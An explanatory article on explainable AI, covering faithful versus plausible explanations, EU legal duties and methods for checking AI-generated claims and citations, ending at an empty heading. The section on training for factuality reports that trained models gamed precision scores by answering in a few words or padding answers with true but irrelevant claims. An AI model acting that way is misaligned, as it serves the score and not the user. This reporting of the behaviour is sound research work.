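# Explainable AI: checking what AI systems produce and building models people can understand

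## What explainable AI is for

Explainable AI is the study of how to show people why an artificial intelligence system gave an output, so that they can judge whether to rely on it. The field developed around systems that classify or predict, such as programs that label photographs or score loan applicants, and in the 2020s many of its researchers turned to systems that write text. Some researchers build models that people can understand, while others compute explanations for models that people can't. Many users also expect help in telling whether an output is correct, but researchers disagree about whether that is part of the field.

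Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 26 pounds. A common upper limit for a single dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and 26 pounds is about 11.8 kilograms, so the answer should be about 177 milligrams. The parent can ask whether the system's answer is right and why the system gave it. A pharmacist can answer the first question without knowing anything about the system, but can't answer the second, which is about the computation that produced the number. The two answers can combine in four ways.

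| | The explanation matches what the system computed | The explanation does not match |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | The system converted pounds to kilograms and multiplied by 15. The explanation shows that calculation. | The system reproduced a dose that web pages often give for two-year-olds. The explanation shows a multiplication that never took place. |
| The answer is wrong | The system skipped the conversion, multiplied 15 by 26 and arrived at 390 mg. The explanation shows exactly that. | The system reproduced 500 mg, the strength of an adult tablet. The explanation shows a neat calculation by weight. |

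The top right cell shows a right answer reached for bad reasons, so the same system might give the same dose for a child half as heavy. In the bottom left cell, the explanation is accurate but the dose is more than double what it should be. A parent who knows that the rule is per kilogram will catch the mistake in the explanation, while one who doesn't may find the calculation reassuring. An explanation can therefore help someone check an answer only if it matches the computation and the reader can judge the steps.

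### Why people cannot simply look inside

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows. A language model is a trained model that produces text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

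The developer of such a model can print out every parameter but would learn very little from them. Large language models have billions of parameters, and usually no single one stands for paracetamol or for the rule about kilograms. The model's knowledge of either is spread over many parameters that also help produce unrelated text. The computation also runs through many layers, in which the effect of one input depends on the others. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, adds that a small change of wording can change the output a great deal. An explanation worked out for one phrasing of a question may therefore not hold for another.

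Such a model is a black-box model, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation between them. A transparent model is designed so that people can follow how its parts produce an output. Examples include a sheet that adds up points for age, blood pressure and smoking, and a short tree of yes-or-no questions.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton separated three meanings of transparency. The first is that a person could work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. The second is that each part of the model has a meaning a person can state, even if the whole is too long to work through. The third is that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution, even if they don't understand the resulting model. Lipton also pointed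 out that using a simple type of model doesn't guarantee transparency, since nobody can hold a weighted sum of ten thousand inputs in their head.

A black-box model, which was not built to be understood, can instead be explained after the fact. The literature calls this a post-hoc explanation. One method is to change the input piece by piece and see how the output changes. Another is to fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can describe the model incorrectly.

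Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg defined the terms for this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Both explanations in the right-hand column of the table are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, as many earlier papers had not, that asking people whether an explanation looks good measures only plausibility, since those people don't know what the model computed either. They also doubted that any explanation of a large model would be perfectly faithful, and proposed that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or not. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for transparent models wherever the stakes are high, partly because a plausible explanation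 can be unfaithful.

### Whether accuracy belongs to the subject

Definitions of explainable AI differ on whether it covers the parent's first question, whether the dose is correct. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* takes the wide view. It lists trustworthiness among the concepts that explainability involves, and describes it as systems consistently producing reliable, fair and ethically sound results. On that reading, checking whether a dose is correct is part of explainable AI.

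*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes the narrow view of explainability. It surveys research on large general-purpose models and divides it into nine subjects, three of which are hallucination, uncertainty and explainability. It defines hallucination as a model giving incorrect "facts" with high confidence, and treats explainability as a way to show how the models work internally. It discusses evaluating the plausibility of explanations separately from evaluating their faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommended.

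The narrow definition is tidier and suits researchers, because checking a statement and examining a computation require very different methods. The wide definition is closer to what people want when they ask a system to explain itself, which is usually a reason to rely on its answer or reject it. The choice between them matters little as long as nobody treats evidence that an answer is accurate as evidence that its explanation is faithful, or the reverse. For example, a 95% score on medical questions doesn't show whether a system's explanations match how it reached its answers, and those answers can be wrong even when the explanations do match.

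### From rule traces to generated text

AI systems were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. MYCIN, a research program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the early 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood using several hundred hand-written rules. One rule was roughly that if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence that the organism is *Bacteroides*. When MYCIN requested a test result, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule that needed it. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could type "how" to see the rules that had led to it. These explanations were always faithful to the program's reasoning because they showed the rules it had applied.

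A trace of MYCIN's reasoning showed which rule had fired but gave no medical reason for believing the rule. MYCIN's rules also left out the strategy behind a diagnosis, so researchers had to add more rules when they built GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students, on top of MYCIN.

Neural networks, whose parameters come from training, have no such rules to display. In the 2010s they overtook older methods at recognising images and speech, and in 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a four-year programme called Explainable AI. Research teams were to produce models that were easier to explain without giving up much accuracy, and to enable users to understand those models, trust them to the right degree and manage them. The teams worked on labelling images and video and on systems that choose actions, such as simulated vehicles, and tested their explanations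 on users.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021), by David Gunning and colleagues who had helped run the programme, reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions. The effect of explanations on users' work was less clear. They helped when the task was hard enough for a person to need them, but the effort of interpreting them could reduce performance. The programme produced a public collection of software, and its leaders concluded that no single method suited every user. This result is more modest than the programme's aims, but probably more useful because it is based on tests with people.

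Most of that work concerned systems with short outputs, such as a label or a move. A language model returns paragraphs, which may contain dozens of separate statements, some right and some wrong, so a single judgment of right or wrong can't cover the whole output. It is also harder to explain why the model produced that output. The essay on the OECD's site gives the example of an accurate summary of a legal text, where nobody can tell which passages the model treated as relevant or what legal knowledge it drew on. A language model will explain its own answer if asked, but the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, and the user has no guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

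### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Developers need explanations to find out what a model has actually learned. One image classifier identified horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs in its training data. Testing it on similar photographs did not reveal the problem, because its accuracy on them was good. Researchers discovered it by computing which parts of each picture had influenced the result. An explanation used for this purpose can be highly technical, but it must accurately reflect how the model reached its result.

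A user, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, must decide what to do with one output, often within a minute. A good explanation leads the doctor to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones, and researchers can establish whether it does so only by testing it on users. An affected person, such as someone refused a loan by a bank, usually never sees the system but wants to know what counted against them, whether the data were correct and what would have changed the result. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, argues that without this information people cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions. An auditor looks for patterns across many cases, such as worse treatment of one group, and needs records and access more than an explanation of any one decision.

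These needs pull apart. A list of the three main factors in a refusal may serve the applicant well and be useless to the developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to cover all of them in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
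- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it has reached sufficient confidence in its output.

The third principle is another name for faithfulness, which Phillips and colleagues distinguish from the accuracy of the decision. The second and third principles can conflict, since a complete account of a large model would be accurate but no one could understand it. The fourth comes closest to addressing whether the answer is right. A dosing assistant that met it would not give a figure when it had no good basis for one.

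### What the law requires

The legal duty to give reasons is older than current AI technology. US lenders who turn down an applicant must state the specific principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In the European Union, the general rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

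Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase required. The EU's Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's credit insufficient. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step does not meet this duty, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

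In the terms above, the court requires the explanation to be both faithful (the principles "actually applied") and understandable. A lender that uses a points sheet can easily meet both requirements. A lender that uses a neural network has to rely on after-the-fact explanations, which may not be faithful.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes further duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says one reason for the law is that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or benefits. Three of the Act's articles are relevant here, and as of December 2026 they are at different stages.

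Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, so the article touches on both of the parent's questions. It does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one of the reasons for the delay. By that month, the standards bodies had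 published one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems.

Article 86 gives a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made it, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The explanations must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right goes further than the GDPR by covering decisions that a human made based on the system's output, as well as fully automated ones. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, notes that it applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

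It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as its starting date, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems under Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027. Under another clause in the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems put on the market before then only if the design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the clause would keep many existing systems outside Article 86 even after 2027.

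Article 50 does apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that it took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. According to the Commission's summary, they must also disclose AI-generated texts on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content.

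This is the only one of the three articles likely to apply to the parent asking about paracetamol, since no organisation has made a decision about the child, but it offers little help with the dose. The trade publication PPC Land reports that, under the guidelines, the marking duty concerns how content was made and its artificial origin. The mark doesn't depend on whether the content is true, so an answer of 390 milligrams would carry the same mark as an answer of 177, and the parent would still have to check the figure.

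## Checking a generated text claim by claim

Researchers check a long answer by splitting it into claims, which are single statements to check separately. They rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, drop any that can't be checked, look for evidence, judge whether it supports each claim, and turn the verdicts into a score. Language models now do most of this work because people are slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check each short biography.

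FActScore checked biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) covered other subjects and used Google searches instead of Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) redesigned the first steps so that the checker would skip statements that are neither true nor false. Much of the work from 2026 tries to fix problems caused by splitting a text into claims.

Suppose the assistant tells the parent: "Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen. It is a gentle choice for little ones. The limit for a single dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, so a child who weighs 26 pounds can take 390 milligrams." The 390 milligram figure is wrong because the system again skipped the conversion to kilograms. Whether a claim check catches the mistake depends on how it handles the last sentence.

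### Splitting the text without losing its meaning

FActScore checks a text by its atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Min and colleagues chose this unit because whole sentences were too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

But very small pieces lose their context. A splitter might turn the assistant's last sentence into "A child can take 390 milligrams". That is true of a child who weighs 26 kilograms, so a checker could find good evidence for it and miss the error. Pronouns cause similar trouble. FActScore left them in place, and Song and colleagues found that it extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to.

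SAFE dealt with this by adding two steps after the split. A language model first rewrites vague references, then decides which claims are relevant enough to check. According to Song and colleagues, these steps made the process slow (100 claims took 35 minutes with GPT-4), and the relevance step discarded claims that could have been checked.

VeriScore uses a single step to extract the claims in a text that can be checked. A language model processes one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after as context. It extracts only claims about an event or a state, and keeps the time, place and other details needed to identify each one. It skips advice, opinion and fiction, so it should leave out "a gentle choice for little ones". In tests, it extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 per sentence from short stories.

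Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about one museum, beginning with the claim that it is a place. Overlapping claims are a problem because they count the same information several times. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues left out its relevance step to save time and money.

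Keeping the details in a claim also has a drawback, because one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. TriQua stores the population figure as the core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker receives all three together but marks which of them is wrong, and each counts separately in the score. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two thirds, whereas VeriScore would give it zero.

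On 157 biographies that people had labelled, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, a small improvement over VeriScore's average of about 9. Partial credit can also be too generous. If TriQua stored 390 milligrams as the core fact and 26 pounds as a qualifier, and marked only the weight as wrong, the most dangerous statement in the answer would still score one half.

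ElementCheck, by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), splits a sentence up for checking only if it is complicated. A language model lists the things the sentence mentions and links any two that the sentence connects in a checkable way. If the links join everything together and no two things are more than three links apart, the system checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it checks each link separately, with the full sentence as context. When the evidence on a link is inconclusive, the system rewrites that part of the sentence as a new claim and searches again.

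Wang and colleagues compared the systems by balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on each type of claim. With two types, supported and unsupported, guessing gives 50%. ElementCheck and VeriScore effectively tied, at 73.8% and 74.4%, on 2,468 sentences that both had judged. ElementCheck did better, at 57.1% to 51.8%, when the systems also had to distinguish false sentences from unsettled ones. It also made fewer calls to a language model, about 26 per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

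Splitting a claim may not improve the verdict when the claim is short and the evidence is already available. Liu and colleagues found that checking such claims whole beat every splitting method they tried, including their own. With one model, whole claims scored 87.6 and TriQua scored 83.5, but with a larger model the gap nearly closed. A likely reason is that each piece adds another chance for a mistake, and wrongly rejecting one piece means rejecting the whole claim. Long answers still need to be divided, if only into sentences, because a single verdict on a page of text doesn't show the reader where the error is.

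### Finding evidence and judging support

Min and colleagues avoided asking whether a claim is true in general. They asked whether a source the reader trusts supports it, and for biographies they chose Wikipedia. SAFE and VeriScore search the web instead. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query and reads the title and short extract of up to ten results. (If the answer cites sources, checking those is a separate task.)

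Web search covers more subjects, but collecting more material doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the checker. It caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences when given ten search extracts, 11% with twenty, and 9% with passages from the full web pages, perhaps because the extra text was mostly irrelevant. A second search, aimed at the part of the sentence that was still unresolved, raised the figure to 52%, but the checker then also rejected more supported sentences.

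FActScore labels each claim "supported" or "not supported", so a false claim gets the same label as a true one that the source doesn't mention. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% unsettled. VeriScore still merges the contradicted and unsettled claims because contradictions were so rare. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

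A checker can miss the evidence for a claim by looking in the wrong place. One biography in the FActScore study placed the writer Zamfir Arbore on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper confirms this, but its article on Arbore does not, and the annotators marked the claim unsupported. A checker that looks for similar wording could easily make the opposite mistake and accept an unsupported claim that nearly matches the evidence. For example, another biography named the baseball player Eric Hacker as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists him as its Pitcher of the Week.

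### Small trained checkers

A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgments. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, to make only these judgments. It takes a document and a sentence and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how well the document supports the sentence. The sentence counts as supported if the number is above 0.5.

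The difficulty was finding training examples that were hard enough. Tang and colleagues started with claims that people had written and used a language model to break each into facts. For every fact, GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences that supported it only when read together, then combined all the pairs into one document. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. A second method had GPT-4 summarise parts of real documents, then deleted sentences from the documents one at a time to see when a summary was no longer supported. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing dataset.

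On ten test sets labelled by people, the best MiniCheck model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, while GPT-4 reached 75.3%. The roughly 13,000 checks cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting the sentences into facts first would have raised GPT-4's cost to $212 and its accuracy by only 0.3 points. These are 2024 prices, but a small model trained for one judgment still needs far less computation than a general one.

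By this measure, both models still got a quarter of the verdicts wrong. MiniCheck also gives no reason for its verdict, and Tang and colleagues trained it only on English. It checks a claim against one document at a time, so it can miss support that is spread over several.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that detects hallucinations, meaning content that a given source doesn't support. Its checker is even smaller, with 435 million parameters, and fits in less than a gigabyte of memory on an ordinary graphics card. HallDetect cuts the source into at most 31 passages of five different lengths. For each claim, it takes the strongest support in any passage and subtracts the strongest contradiction in any passage. If the result is zero or below for even one claim, it flags the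 whole answer. On three of four test sets, HallDetect beat other methods running on the same modest hardware.

Flagging a whole answer for one bad claim makes sense for a medical question, where a single wrong dose makes the rest of the answer irrelevant. This approach is less useful for an encyclopedia article, because the checker will nearly always reject something in a long text.

### Computing a score

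Most systems score a text by averaging over its claims. FActScore calculates the share of an answer's claims that the source supports (claim precision), then averages that share over all the prompts the model didn't refuse to answer. Every claim has the same weight, so an answer with nine harmless true claims and one dangerously wrong dose scores 0.90.

Precision alone also rewards saying very little. A model that writes one safe sentence can score 1.0. SAFE therefore introduced a second number, recall, which compares the supported claims with a target number K. If an answer has C checkable claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

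- precision P = S / C
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. If an answer has 10 checkable claims, the evidence supports 8 of them, and K is 16, then precision is 8/10 = 0.80 and recall is 8/16 = 0.50. F1@K is then 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30, or about 0.62.

Suppose that two of the 8 supported claims have nothing to do with the question. The parent asked about a dose, and the assistant added where the manufacturer has its head office and when the company was founded. Without those two claims, the answer has 8 claims, 6 of them supported. Precision falls to 6/8 = 0.75, recall to 6/16 = 0.375 and F1@K to 0.50. These two claims had raised F1@K by 0.12 without helping the parent.

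The choice of K matters as much as the padding, and researchers choose it differently. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, SAFE based K on the answer length people prefer. VeriScore uses the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being compared. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which tests a way to make models leave out claims they are unsure of, uses the median number of supported claims. With either median, adding a wordy model to the comparison can lower the other models' scores even though their answers haven't changed.

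### What happens when developers train on these scores

Developers also use such scores to train models, by rewarding answers that score well. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-tests five published methods of training models to be more factual, rebuilding each one: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The original papers all reported gains, but each used its own base model, data and measure. Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in a setting close to the original, and none fully reproduced its published results.

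They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested every version on 495 requests for biographies, 253 general instructions, and 1,817 short questions. They used VeriScore to score the responses to the biography requests and general instructions. No method was significantly better overall than the original model. On biographies, the original model had a precision of 0.351, and the four methods that still produced full answers scored between 0.281 and 0.343.

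FAITH scored highest on biographies, at 0.374, because it had learned to answer in a few words. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 for the untrained model. On the general instructions, it averaged 0.101 because its answers often contained no checkable claim, which the scoring treats as a precision of zero. Excluding those answers would have raised the average to 0.781. A precision score therefore means little without the number of claims.

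Irrelevant claims were common. FactGRPO's training reward goes up with supported claims almost regardless of whether they address the request, and 36% of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant. The other methods that gave long answers included such claims about as often, so the reward may not have caused them, but it did nothing to discourage them. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. After this filtering, FactGRPO did beat the untrained model on biographies, with an F1@K of 0.342 against 0.325. The only other significant gain was FAITH's, which came from its shorter answers.

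Two members of the team also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where their labels agreed, 99% of the claims the filter had kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it had removed were irrelevant. The true drop in precision is therefore smaller than the measured 4 to 15 points. VeriScore's own verdicts were also more reliable when it accepted a claim (97% correct) than when it rejected one (65%), so its precision figures are probably too low.

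How factuality was measured affected the results more than the training did. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods, and changing K shifted F1@K by more than 0.1. Amatya and colleagues used one fairly small model, trained each version only once, and trained for less time than the original papers did. Their study is good evidence that the published gains are fragile, but it doesn't establish that training for factuality can't work, particularly on larger models.

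### Claims that no source can settle

Evidence for checking claims quickly becomes scarce once a text moves away from famous subjects. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. Each model began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones. The number of links from the starting article is a rough measure of a subject's obscurity.

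A companion paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), describes an audit of 20,092 claims from articles on 2,010 subjects. A language model extracted about ten claims from each article and compared them with Wikipedia, or with up to three pages from 133 vetted websites when Wikipedia had no article. It searched for the subject's name only, so that the wording of a false claim couldn't influence which evidence turned up. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model:

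| Distance from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Claims unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 links | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 links | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The share of contradicted claims stays at 2% or below, while the share of unsettled ones grows more than tenfold. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that there is too little evidence to check claims about obscure subjects, and that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about them. They may be right about some of the claims. For an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and settled none of the others, but the vetted websites supported five of the other six.

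But the audit can't establish this in general. An invented detail about a little-known person is the kind of claim that no page contradicts, so we would expect a low rate of contradiction whether the model's claims are accurate or invented. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023. The share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

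The reported accuracy also depends on how researchers treat unsettled claims. In the random sample, it is 97.1% if they leave those claims out and 68.4% if they count them as failures. Both figures describe the same articles, but a reader would judge the model very differently depending on which one they saw.

### How often current models are wrong

The clearest absolute error rates for long answers by leading models come from OpenAI's tests of its own products. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, covers answers to prompts like those ChatGPT users send. With web browsing, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%.

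The rates were lower on public test questions. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* lists hallucination rates for the same GPT-5 version of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two halves of LongFact, a question set from SAFE's developers, and 3.7% on FActScore's biographies. With browsing, these fell to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Browsing helped most with biographies, where the model's memory was least reliable.

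For the later GPT-5.2, the news site Aigazine reports from OpenAI's documentation that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of answers contained a major error. The second figure is larger because an answer contains many claims. If errors occurred independently at 0.8% per claim, an answer with 50 claims would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Aigazine also gives 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5's reasoning version, which don't match the 4.5% and 4.8% in OpenAI's earlier chart. The two sets of figures evidently come from different tests, so they aren't comparable.

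Figures for 2026 models are harder to use. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's May 2026 statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 10% to about 5% or from 1% to about 0.5%, a difference that would matter to a patient. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that its technical document didn't always properly explain how the company had run its evaluations.

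Tests from outside the companies tend to be narrow. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted faulty answers in conversations about stroke care. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave no answers containing made-up information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one. Among the models tested in October 2025, GPT-5 gave two, Gemini 2.5 Pro three and o3 nine. The newer models did better, as in OpenAI's figures, but the test covered only one specialty and one language, and its counts of faulty answers don't give an error rate per claim.

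### What the answer leaves out

A claim check covers only the statements in the text. Suppose the assistant corrects its arithmetic and tells the parent 177 milligrams, adds the drug's American name, and explains the per-kilogram rule, but never mentions how long to wait before the next dose. Every claim would pass, but the parent could still give the child too much by repeating the dose too soon.

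The recall in F1@K doesn't detect omissions because it counts the supported claims in an answer, regardless of which facts they state. Ten facts about the drug's history would raise recall as much as ten facts about giving the drug safely. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their audit doesn't measure omissions either, and that an article can have high precision and still be incomplete or misleading.

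One remedy is to list in advance the facts a good answer should contain and then look for them. A 2025 method called VeriFact does this with reference facts that people and language models supply. Liu and colleagues left recall out of TriQua because drawing up such a list, like choosing K, adds another subjective judgment. A pharmacist could write the list for a question about paracetamol in a few minutes and most colleagues would agree with it, but historians would disagree about what belongs on a list for why the Roman Republic fell.

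## Tracing an answer to its sources

Many assistants now search the web before they answer and link to sources after their statements. If the parent's assistant gives 177 milligrams with a link to a health service's dosage page, the parent can open the page and look for the rule. The link alone is not enough to settle the parent's questions about whether the figure is right and where the system got it. The page may not contain the rule, and the system may have produced the figure from memory and found the page afterwards.

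### How an answer gets its citations

Most assistants that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents related to the question and gives the language model both the question and the documents. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested a typical system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (words or word fragments). For each question, a keyword search picked 30 passages, and a second program reordered them by relevance. The top five went to Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which to cite, wrote an answer, and then wrote it again with citations.

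Some systems write the answer from memory and then search for pages that agree with it. Others read retrieved pages, write an answer without citations, and run a second search for pages to cite. In both designs, the citations come from a search run after the answer was written, so they can't show how the model arrived at it. The model may also write a web address itself instead of copying one from the search results.

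Checking a citation means finding out, in order, whether the page exists, whether it is on the subject, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model used it. A program can do the first check by opening the address. The next two require reading the page, and the last requires experiments on the model.

### Does the page exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the web addresses that ten systems cited when answering 100 research questions. Two of the systems were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. A program requested every address and, when a request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy showed that the page had once existed, so the researchers counted a dead address as invented only if it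 had no copy.

By this test, between 5% and 18% of the addresses each system cited were dead, and the systems had invented 3% to 13% of all the addresses they cited. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rates of both. It also cited the most addresses, 113 per question, so its average report contained about 15 invented ones. About two thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's research agent had once been real pages, which suggests that it was using an out-of-date search index.

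The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it counts as invented. This inflates the reported rates of 3% to 13%. Rao and colleagues still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they left out addresses that blocked their program. But when they opened a sample of these in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites, so including them would have added very few invented addresses.

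Dead links were more common in some subjects than others. In a second test, on questions written by experts, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare. Health organisations often move or withdraw pages when their guidance changes, which may explain some of the difference.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a checking tool called urlhealth and let them correct their citations before finishing. On 435 questions, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the tool still classed 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, and it couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the three models' links, often because sites blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction.

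The tool checks only whether a page exists. A model could pass this check by replacing an invented address with that of a live page that doesn't support the statement, and Rao and colleagues didn't measure how often that happened.

### Does the page support the statement?

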